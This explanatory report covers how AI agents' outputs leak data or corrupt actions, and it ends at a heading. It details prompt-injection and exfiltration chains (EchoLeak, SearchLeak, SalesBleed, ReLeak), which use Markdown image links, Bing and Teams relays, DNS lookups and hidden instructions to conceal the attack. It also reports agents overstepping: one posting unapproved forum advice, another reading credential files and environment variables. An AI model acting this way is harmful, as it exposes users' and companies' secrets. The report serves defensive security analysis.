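# How the outputs of AI agents harm later steps, data and users, and how those outputs are restricted

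## What an agent's output is and whom it can harm

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and has tools. A chatbot takes a question and returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also search a mailbox, run a program, edit a database or send a message, and the result of one step feeds into the next. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. An agent system's output is everything it emits, including the reply on the screen, tool calls, code, files, saved notes and messages to other agents.

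An invented office assistant with ordinary powers illustrates the dangers. It works for a company's accounts department and reads incoming mail, including mail from suppliers. It can look up payroll and payment records, send messages inside and outside the company, and change a payment before the bank executes it. One morning a clerk asks it to deal with a supplier's email about an unpaid invoice.

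### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. It includes standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then generates either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer.

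The clerk's errand might take four rounds. The assistant first calls the mail tool, which adds the text of the supplier's email to the context. It then calls the payments database, which adds the invoice record. In the third round it calls the mail tool again to reply to the supplier, and in the fourth it reports to the clerk. When it writes the reply, the context already holds the clerk's request, text from someone outside the company and the company's own records, one after another.

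The model emits text, and ordinary code turns that text into an action at the bank, so a rule can be applied between the two. Because the agent runs in a loop, what the model writes in one round becomes part of its input in the next. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Bolin explains that in an early implementation, the model wrote a summary, which became the new input. An error in such a summary is hard to notice later because the text that would have contradicted it is no longer in the input.

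### Outputs and their sinks

A sink is the program, data store, agent or person that receives an output and acts on it. An output's possible effects depend on the sink at least as much as on the wording. Suppose the assistant writes "The supplier's new account number ends in 4471", and this is false.

| Output | Sink | Effect of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The clerk | She reads a claim, and can telephone the supplier to check it |
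| Tool call that changes a payment | The payments system | The next transfer goes to the wrong account |
| Outgoing message | Someone else's mailbox | A third party learns, or thinks it learns, a supplier's bank details |
| Code or file | An interpreter, or a spreadsheet that feeds the payment run | Every later run uses the wrong account |
| Memory entry | The assistant's own context next month | The assistant starts from a false premise that it has no reason to doubt |
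| Message to another agent | That agent's context | The other agent may pay, file or forward on the strength of it |
| Log entry | Whoever can read the log | More people see the number than need to |

AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, lists four outbound paths that need inspection for sensitive data: responses to users, messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs. Course slides from UT Austin concentrate on destinations where output can directly change or disclose something: the shell (the program that executes typed commands), files, the network, code repositories and cloud services. OWASP, a software security foundation, uses the term "improper output handling" in its risk lists for the failure in which a program executes the text it receives.

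Most of these rows would be empty for a chatbot. *Agent Security RFI* notes that one chatbot's output becomes another's input only if a person copies and pastes it, whereas agents may feed one another directly, write to shared memory, and do so across networks that include agents outside the user's control. Copying and pasting was tedious, but it let a person see each output before passing it on.

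Protection also differs from sink to sink, so a sandbox may restrict only some of an agent's outputs. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools plugged in from outside, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Three kinds of harm

Damage to confidentiality means that data reaches someone not entitled to it, as when the assistant attaches a payroll file to its reply to the supplier. Damage to integrity means that something untrustworthy determines data or actions that should be trustworthy, as when a line in the supplier's email redirects a payment or leaves a false note in memory. Security engineers usually add availability, which means that systems and data are there when people need them. Agents mostly damage availability through a loss of integrity. For example, an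 agent that deletes the wrong database has first taken an action it should not have taken.

The remaining harm is to the judgement of the person who reads or approves the output. If the assistant describes a changed payment as "routine correction, details verified" and the clerk clicks approve, the approval is worthless, even though no data has leaked and no software has malfunctioned. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, include this among the ten risks they chose in response to reported incidents. They describe confident, polished explanations that misled operators into approving harmful actions. They also describe poisoned memory and forged messages between agents.

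Other papers divide the field differently. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses "integrity" for nearly everything, including secrecy. Its term "judgment integrity" concerns the agent's own decisions, for example when a submitted paper sways the agent reviewing it. Separating confidentiality from integrity is useful in practice because a system may protect one and fail at the other, so *AgentSecBench* (2026) tests them separately. In one test, the agent should summarise a document without following an instruction it contains. In another, the context contains a different customer's secret.

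A wrong answer does harm only when a sink acts on it. If the assistant misreads the invoice date, and the clerk glances at the answer and closes the window, the mistake does no harm. The sink can be a person, as Meta found in 2026. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a wrong answer to the forum without the colleague's approval. An employee followed it, and engineers without clearance gained access to company and user data, for almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) and for over two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data was mishandled. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that Meta's spokesperson also stressed that the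 agent itself had made no technical changes. That is accurate but a weak defence, because the agent's output was a forum post and the sink was an employee who trusted it. The post first damaged that employee's judgement, which then led to the damage to confidentiality.

### Prompt injection

Nobody attacked Meta, but in other cases an outsider writes the text that causes the harm. Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* emphasizes that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model through the content of the conversation. In the office, the supplier's email (or one that only appears to come from the supplier) might contain a paragraph that asks for payroll details "for reconciliation", worded like a colleague's request.

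In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its own rules. They then dismiss prompt injection as only a risk of embarrassing replies. The two differ in who is harmed. A jailbreaker gets the output he asked for, whereas prompt injection harms a company whose employee did nothing unusual.

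Prompt injection works because a model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Developers insert markers that assign each stretch of text a role, and the roles are ranked; Codex prioritises system, then developer, then user, then assistant. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the model's design forces it to follow them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent because, as he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'" inside it.

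Training does teach models to give different weight to text in different roles, but early measurements of how reliably they do so were discouraging. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed the first formal measure of this separation, and none of the models they tested scored high. Those models are now old, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied newer ones in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the differences the markers made to the activations.

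Then the researchers applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability when the markers were correct, 83% when the researchers removed the markers, and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as user text. The result depended on the style of the passages and hardly at all on the markers. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

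In the same experiments, plain injections, in which a fake user command is hidden in a web page, succeeded in only 0–2% of attempts on all but one of the models tested. Ye and colleagues attribute this more to memorisation of familiar attacks than to any understanding of where the text came from. They cite human testers who approach 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, the low rates apply to attacks that resemble those in the training data and are weak evidence of how well the models would resist new ones.

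OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which relies on plausible requests rather than crude commands. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like a routine follow-up on personnel paperwork, and it worked half the time in testing. Delimiters and warnings in the prompt help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they do not create a hard security boundary. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

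Even a better-trained assistant would have to let the supplier's email influence it. It has to take the invoice number from the email, and it may have to tell the supplier when the money will arrive, which discloses company data by design. A rule that untrusted text must have no effect would make the assistant useless. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but with a model that never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as relatively secure if the reference agent also has every leak found in the agent. Telling the supplier the payment date passes this test if the clerk's request called for it, but sending the payroll file does not.

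### Planted text and plain error

NIST's notice separates adversarial attacks from the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. The second group includes mistakes, as well as models that exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives. The payments system receives the same transfer to the wrong account whether the assistant misread a digit or followed a planted request. The UT Austin slides include both causes, describing the source of a dangerous output as controlled by an "attacker—or accident", with a stale file as one example.

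Misread digits occur at some rate, and halving that rate halves the losses. An attacker who fails, however, can rephrase and send another email. This is why Willison criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which in web security he calls "very much a failing grade". A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch a misread digit, but a rule that someone must telephone the supplier before any payment goes to a new account guards against both.

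### The lethal trifecta

An agent is vulnerable to data theft when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. The office assistant meets all three conditions because it can read payroll records, receive suppliers' emails and send messages. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) analyses a case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot also met all three.

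Data theft requires all three parts. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. Private data includes the clerk's own messages and the assistant's saved notes as well as databases. Without untrusted content, an outsider cannot steer the agent, though the agent can still send payroll data to the wrong address by mistake. Without a way to send data out, the data stays where it is. This last part is the hardest to confirm as removed, because a web request, an image that loads from an outside server or a link that the user clicks can all carry data. The parts don't have to be present on the same day. If the assistant saves a note from a planted email on Monday and opens the payroll file on Thursday, it has combined untrusted content with private data.

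The three together make theft possible but not certain. By OpenAI's own account, most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Willison lists fourteen working exploits against commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which left the model as likely as before to follow an attacker's instructions.

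Blocking outbound data does not protect integrity. David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line of text in his CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve him. The candidate wants only the score, so he doesn't need the system to leak confidential data or send him a reply. Similarly, the fraudster who changes a payment through a supplier's email never has to see the company's records. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests. Its help page, which Willison quotes with approval, warns that planted text in an uploaded file or a cached web page could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. A looser condition is enough for corruption, and OpenAI's engineers borrow it from conventional security analysis. The system needs only a source, through which an attacker can influence it, and a sink, which is something dangerous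 in the wrong context. An assistant that could neither read payroll nor send a message would still meet this condition if it read suppliers' mail and could change a payment.

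## Disclosure without an attacker

Willison's trifecta describes theft, in which an outsider's text steers the agent. An agent can also disclose private data when nobody has planted anything, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection could do it. For example, the supplier might ask only when the company will pay. The assistant replies with the date and attaches the whole payment record, including the clerk's note that the company is short of cash this month. The supplier's question and the clerk's instruction were both reasonable, but the company has told a creditor something it would have kept private.

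### What counts as a leak

Under the simplest definition, data is either secret or not, and a leak is any release of secret data. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines a leak as a flow of information that breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a flow requires knowing who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence or with the subject's consent.

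Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a scenario in which the two definitions lead to different results. Jane Thompson's agent holds Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, asks for it. Suppose a psychiatrist who is about to treat Mark asks for it too. If the diagnosis is tagged "secret", the agent refuses both requests, and the psychiatrist has to work without it. If it has no tag, the agent gives it to both. Under contextual integrity, telling the psychiatrist is proper and telling Emily is a leak, even though the agent sends the same words to each.

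A list of approved recipients would only partly repair the simple definition. It would lead to the wrong decision if the psychiatrist were asking on behalf of Mark's employer, or if Mark had told Jane to keep Emily informed, because the terms for sharing the information would have changed.

Contextual integrity defines a leak better, but it's much harder for an agent, or a program that supervises one, to apply. Ordinary code can check a tag, but it can't easily check whether Mark consented, and people disagree about what a former spouse is entitled to know. In one version of the scenario, Emily writes that Mark has agreed and that she is in a meeting with a specialist at that moment. If true, this might well change whether the disclosure counts as a leak, but the agent has only her word for it.

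### How agents overshare

The most obvious case is copying too much. A database tool usually returns a whole record rather than a single field, so the due date arrives in the context together with the clerk's note, with nothing to mark which of them the reply needs. According to Shim and colleagues, AgentDAM, a benchmark for agents that navigate websites, measures both explicit disclosure and data minimisation, the practice of using only the data a task requires. The assistant's attachment would fail the data minimisation standard even if the company had never classified the note as secret.

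An assistant with memory can also reveal a fact from one task in another where it does not belong. Suppose the clerk told the assistant about her chemotherapy so that it could arrange her leave. A month later she asks it to postpone a call with a supplier, and it tells the supplier that her treatment is the reason. Deleting the fact would not solve the problem, because the assistant should be able to use it again the next time she needs leave. CIMemories tests models on this kind of reuse by giving them stored facts about a user that are appropriate for some tasks but not others.

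Small error rates add up here, because every new task is another chance to misplace the same fact. If an agent did so in one task out of a hundred, and each task were independent of the rest, the chance of at least one slip over fifty tasks would be 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. (The rate is invented. The arithmetic is the reason to test a memory over many tasks and not just one.)

An agent can also disclose a fact without writing it down. SPILLAGE, a study of web agents, found that they disclosed information through clicks, scrolling and navigation. For example, the clerk might ask for a new office chair, and the assistant, which has read her mail, might go straight to the shop's section for people recovering from spinal surgery. The shop could record that visit. A filter that checks the assistant's outgoing messages for medical terms would miss this disclosure because the assistant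 never sent any such terms.

### Knowing a norm and following it

In early tests of contextual integrity, language models answered questions about whether a secret may be shared with a particular person. PrivacyLens (2024) also examined what models did as agents, with tools and a task to finish. Models that could state a privacy norm still broke it when they carried out an instruction. Prompting them to protect privacy reduced improper disclosure but did not eliminate it, even in the leading models of the time.

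A likely reason is that asking whether Emily may be told the diagnosis makes it clear that the subject is privacy. When the agent is asked to "send Emily an update" instead, it has to notice the privacy problem itself while also attending to dates, names and tone.

Those models are now old, and a successor, PrivacyLens-Live, has since turned the static scenarios into live runs with real tool calls. The weakness was still present in 2026. Shim and colleagues tested an agent whose prompt required an identity check and then a request for the subject's consent whenever someone asked for information. The agent leaked 1.9–3.0% of the protected items under the attacks this procedure was designed to stop, but 43.8–75.6% when the person asking disguised the request, for example as an invitation to fill in a shared page.

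These rates were measured under deliberate extraction, so they don't show how much agents overshare with honest correspondents. They help explain the gap that PrivacyLens found, though. The agent had been given the rule but did not apply it, because it never classified the task as a request for information. Honest colleagues also send invitations to fill in shared pages every day, so the same failure could happen without an attacker.

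### The model provider as a recipient

Most of the recipients discussed so far are people the agent writes to. An outside model provider is also a recipient, but it is easily overlooked because it takes part in every task. Unless a company runs the model on its own machines, the software around the model sends the provider the context, including whatever the agent has read, in every round of the loop.

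TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a disclosure of this kind at one company in 2026. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine some proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The configuration file that held the token also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service.

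Then the assistant encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials. Environment variables are settings that programs share, and they often include passwords. The assistant then wrote a message acknowledging the leak and recommending that the engineer replace the exposed credentials.

The task needed only one token, and strictly the model didn't need to see even that one, since a program could have used it instead. Under contextual integrity, sending the human resources token to the provider was already a leak, unless the company had agreed to send such things there. The case does not show that anyone at the provider looked at the credentials or misused them. It is also a single case from an interested party. NordLayer observed it with AI Scout, a product it sells for monitoring employees'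 use of AI, according to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*. The account does not include how many other sessions went by without trouble.

The conditions for this kind of disclosure are common, though. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* describes what the company's own agents can access on a developer's computer. Their file operations skip files on the project's ignore list, where developers usually include files that contain passwords. But the shell commands they run can open those files, as well as files outside the project. The agents can also read all but three of the session's environment variables.

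People supply many of the secrets themselves. *The New .env*, a study by the security vendor Radware, examines the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of every session. It attributes more than eight in ten of the exposed keys to a person who typed them in. A key in such a file enters the agent's context every session, even when the task doesn't need it.

Credentials that an agent's software saves can end up public. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ticks "don't ask again", the software saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found such files in 103,617 public code repositories and secrets in 1,994 of them, just under 2%. Claude had co-authored the change to the file in 539 of 1,105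 repositories with exposed real secrets, or about half, but this doesn't show how many of the developers had told it to publish everything in the folder.

### The Dragos experiment

A company that sends prompts to a provider can't normally see where the prompts go next. From July to November 2026, a team at Dragos, a cybersecurity firm, investigated this by sending nearly two million prompts to AI services. The team planted canary tokens in the prompts, which were credentials and web addresses that existed nowhere else and that no legitimate system had a reason to use. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) reports three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and providers ignoring settings against data retention.

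According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays Ars Technica's account, the team planted each secret as bait in only one request to one provider, so anyone who later tried the secret must have got it, directly or through others, from that request. The team also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and tracked which routes led to someone using the bait.

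Intruders had been reading requests at at least three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos contacted them. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the earliest intrusion to mid-July. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the intruders in the largest case took about two hundred Amazon cloud keys, tested some within hours, and used them to make tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. The companies had processed the bait alongside real customers' prompts, which the intruders almost certainly also copied.

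Resellers on a marketplace for model access could view and keep customers' prompts just by using standard logging. Some prompts sent to providers in the United States ended up with AI organisations in China, and one planted link appeared in a Chinese company's internal chat.

Some of these prompts carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing requests and responses. UA.News reports that one Chinese laboratory's systems visited the planted addresses after more than half of the requests sent to its models from July through October, and after about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

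Use of a stolen bait key proves that someone copied the prompt and meant to exploit it, but a visit to a planted address is weaker evidence. If the visit comes within seconds, it may be from an automated system that opens every link it meets, which shows that the link was disclosed but not that it was stored. A late visit does show storage. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Dragos sent it, so some system or person had kept it for that long.

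The bait also detects only people who use it. A thief who reads a business plan but leaves the planted key alone goes unnoticed, so the experiment can't establish that any provider is safe. Techno-Science points out that it doesn't show that all providers disclose conversations either. The laboratory's two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the industry. Because the team wrote the secrets into the prompts itself, its results cover only what happens to a credential after it enters a prompt. They don't measure how often working agents put credentials there, and the coding assistant's ten sessions are only anecdotal evidence of that.

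OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. OpenRouter maintains that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Nothing Dragos reported contradicts this, but it is of limited comfort to a customer who chose OpenRouter and had never heard of the company that lost the data.

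ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises the explanations that three of the providers have published. At Phala, an attacker compromised a server that was processing requests. Novita's routing was misconfigured for more than five months and sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential for a code repository, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts.

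Moore concludes that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". A retention setting is the receiving company's promise about what it will store. It doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive. Moore infers that this happened in at least some cases, because the stolen prompts included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran.

### Data minimisation and its costs

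Most of these disclosures involved data that the recipient had no use for, so the direct remedy is to withhold it. This works best before the data enters the context, because a fact that the agent never reads can't appear in its replies, memory or clicks, or in the provider's logs. The payments tool in the office could return only a due date. In the coding assistant's case, a small program could hold the GitLab token and make the request, so that the model received only the proposed changes. TechRadar similarly advises keeping sensitive credentials apart from other files and storing valuable passwords in a vault.

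Somebody has to decide in advance what each task needs, which is difficult because people use agents largely for tasks they haven't planned in detail. If they allow too little, the work stops or someone finds a way round the restriction. NordLayer's monitoring also found an example of this. A company's official connection appeared to stop an assistant from reading internal documentation, so an employee asked whether a newly created access token would open another route, and the assistant confirmed that it did. Because such restrictions give employees a reason to look for other routes, TechRadar recommends approved routes as well as prohibitions.

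Automatic redaction needs less planning and takes little effort. A filter scans the prompt before it is sent and removes whatever resembles a credential. Moore recommends this, among other measures. But scanners look for known formats, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string, and Apiiro found that they mostly miss a password typed as an ordinary word in a command. A diagnosis or a note about cash flow has no format for them to match.

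Shim and colleagues write the trade-off as an optimisation problem. Let *R* be the sensitive records and *O* the agent's outputs. The aim is to

minimise Disc(*O*, *R*) subject to Util(*O*) ≥ γ,

where Disc measures how much of the records the outputs disclose, Util measures how well the agent completes legitimate work, and γ is the lowest acceptable level of that work. Without the condition, an agent that emits nothing would be perfect. In their own tests, a defence that checks every write and share outside the model's context limited leakage to 0–3.3% of protected items and retained 72.4% utility on benign tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the defences they compared it with. Three and a half points is a modest price, though a company whose assistant already fails a quarter of its tasks may not see it that way.

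If Disc counts every appearance of Mark's diagnosis, it counts the letter to his psychiatrist as a failure, even though that disclosure is proper under contextual integrity. The measure has to exclude proper disclosures, so using it still requires deciding which disclosures are proper.

For that letter, minimisation can remove Mark's address history and old session notes, but not the diagnosis, which is the reason for writing. The agent must read the diagnosis and send it, and its context may then hold both the diagnosis and Emily's next email. Another benchmark, TRAP, tests whether a model in this situation can use private fields in an authorised tool call and still refuse to reveal them in conversation. Jane could reduce the risk by having one run of the agent write the referral and another, which never sees the diagnosis, answer Emily. The model provider would receive the diagnosis either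 way, unless Jane hosted the model herself, which Moore recommends and Cybernews notes is expensive.

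## Data theft through links, images and tool calls

An agent can leak payroll records to a stranger by producing a web address that contains them. The leak happens when a program or person requests that address, so even an agent with no tool for sending messages can leak data this way.

### How a web address carries data

A web address names a server and specifies what it should return, and almost any text can follow the server's name. When a customer searches a shop's website, for instance, the search words usually appear at the end of the address. The server reads the whole address before answering, and most servers log it. If the office assistant produces an address on a fraudster's server that ends in an employee's salary, any request for that address delivers the salary. The server may well return an error page, but it will already have logged the salary.

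In the simplest case, which Willison describes, planted text makes the model put private data in the address of a link, and clicking the link sends the data to the attacker. Putting the data in the address of an image removes the need for a click, because chat windows usually load images as soon as they display a reply. The victim may notice only a broken image.

Chat programs can also request links by themselves. When a message with a link arrives in a work chat, the program often fetches the page to show its title and a small picture. If the assistant posts such a message, the preview may send the data in the link before any colleague has read the message. An agent that reads the title and description in a preview also takes in text written by the page's owner.

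A name lookup can leak data before any page loads. A computer finds a server by querying the domain name system (DNS), which translates the server's name into a numeric address. The query usually reaches a machine that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can read any data placed in the name, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed. One lookup can carry a password, but a long document takes many because names are short.

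An agent with a web tool can make the request itself, so the address doesn't have to appear in the reply.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, chats and files. The version that the security firm Aim Labs attacked in January 2025 could not send an email on its own, but it leaked data through a chain of weaknesses known as EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack from Aim Labs' report.

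The attackers sent an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier that checked incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot, but it let the email through because the attackers had worded their instructions as a business request to the human recipient.

The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched her data for relevant material and put the email in the same context as internal files. No safeguard separated the outsider's text from the company's at this point. Reddy and Gujral treat this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the access it needs.

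Copilot followed the planted request and wrote a reply containing a link to the attackers' server, with confidential data in the address. A filter was supposed to remove outside links from replies. Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a notation for formatting text that has two ways of writing a link. The address can come directly after the linked words, or elsewhere in the text with a short label connecting the two. The filter recognised only the direct form, so the attackers had Copilot use the form with a label. At this stage, a user still had to click the link for the theft to work.

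Markdown has the same two forms for images, so the attackers turned the link into an image that the chat window would load automatically. Microsoft's content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load material, blocked the image at first because the attackers' server was not on the list.

The policy's list of permitted addresses included a Microsoft Teams service that produces link previews by fetching whatever address it receives. The attackers put their own address inside a request to that service. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams then sent the data to the attackers' server, a second destination that the policy did not check.

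The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's reply gave the employee no hint that the email was involved. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because she didn't have to open the email, though she did have to use Copilot.

Of the three safeguards that failed, only the classifier had to judge what a text meant. The link filter and the content security policy applied fixed rules and worked as written, but their developers had overlooked one notation in the filter and one service in the policy.

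Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak outside the researchers' tests, so they overstate the case when they call it the first time someone weaponised prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, says its technical chief had already made Copilot reveal sensitive data in a demonstration at a conference in 2024.

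### SearchLeak and SalesBleed

Two later attack chains reached the same result in different ways. In *SearchLeak* (2026), Varonis describes its own discovery of an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026) summarises what Zenity found in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records.

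| | SearchLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| How the instruction arrived | Inside a link to Copilot's search page | In a public form for sales enquiries |
| What the victim did | Clicked the link once | Nothing; an agent processed the enquiry |
| Sink that released the data | The browser displaying the reply, with Bing as a relay | The domain name system, through name lookups |
| Safeguard that failed | Late clean-up of the reply; a list of allowed domains that included Bing | Removal of links to domains outside a trusted list |
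| Repair | Microsoft changed its own servers in early June 2026 | Salesforce closed the gap in link removal on 18 August 2026 |

SearchLeak put the attacker's instructions in a link, so it needed no planted document. Copilot's search page accepts a query in its URL, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Copilot treated that query as an instruction and ran it immediately. Because the attacker's words arrived as if the employee had typed them, a defence that treats only emails and web pages as untrusted would not have covered them. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, which link filters were unlikely to flag, according to The Next Web.

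Microsoft's safeguard converted any web code in the reply to plain text to stop the browser from loading images, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays a reply as it arrives, so by then it had already requested the image. The request went through Bing, as it had gone through Teams in EchoLeak. The content security policy allowed Bing, and Bing's image search fetches any picture address it receives.

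In its demonstration, Varonis stole the subject line of an email. Login codes and password resets often appear in subject lines, and the attacker could also ask for calendar entries and files. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it only 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

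OpenAI's ChatGPT had the same weakness. *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Zenity's account of a link that opened ChatGPT's tool for building agents and ran an instruction contained in the link's URL. If the victim was logged in and had access to workspace agents and at least one connected service, such as a mailbox, one click built an agent that ran every hour with its approval prompts switched off. The agent took its tasks from the attacker's emails and sent the results back by email. Unlike a single request, it would have kept leaking data until someone found it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026.

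An earlier attack, ForcedLeak, used the same sales form as SalesBleed. The security firm Noma reported it in July 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4. Salesforce had a list of domains from which its pages could load images, and one of those domains had expired. Noma's researchers registered it and received the data there, as Willison explains. Salesforce corrected the list and introduced Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from producing links to domains that are not on the list.

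In June 2026, Zenity reported an attack that Trusted URLs did not stop. Zenity submitted a form containing hidden instructions. When an agent processed the enquiry, it looked up customer records and leaked company names and deal sizes through domain name lookups. The instructions could have requested any data the agent's query tool could reach. Salesforce's fix blocked this route.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* also list an August 2025 change to the confirmation setting for several agent actions, including cancelling an order, to protect against prompt injection. A confirmation prompt can stop an unwanted action, but it does not protect against data leaking when the agent displays an answer, because displaying answers is the agent's purpose.

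### ReLeak

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot that Simonovich's team at Cato Networks had found. Each starts with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering a legitimate request, but the mechanism that sends the data out differs.

One of the attacks Cato found used an image address and, like SearchLeak, relayed the request through Bing. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, according to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, so Bing was apparently still usable as a relay weeks after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses, and fixing any one of them would have stopped it, so a patch can stop one attack and still leave weaknesses that later attacks can use.

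In another attack, Copilot saved a file that contained a link with data in its address. Microsoft's background processes requested the link one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file. In the remaining attack, Copilot ran a program that contacted the attacker's server directly. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox for such programs blocked outgoing traffic, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the traffic got through.

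A list of domains for the browser does not stop either of these requests, because neither comes from a browser. Products designed to limit outgoing requests can have similar gaps. OpenAI closed one in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode in September 2026, according to InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026).

Microsoft patched the flaws behind the three ReLeak attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no criminal use. ThreatCluster describes SearchLeak as a demonstration with no observed exploitation, and Poireault mentions no theft through SalesBleed. The firms that found these flaws sell security products and have a reason to stress the danger, but the vendors' repairs confirm that the flaws existed.

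No thefts are known, but that is only moderately reassuring, because when Teams or Bing makes the final request, the customer's network records contain only traffic to Microsoft. Microsoft is therefore in a better position to look for past thefts than the company that would have lost the data.

### The Silent Egress experiments

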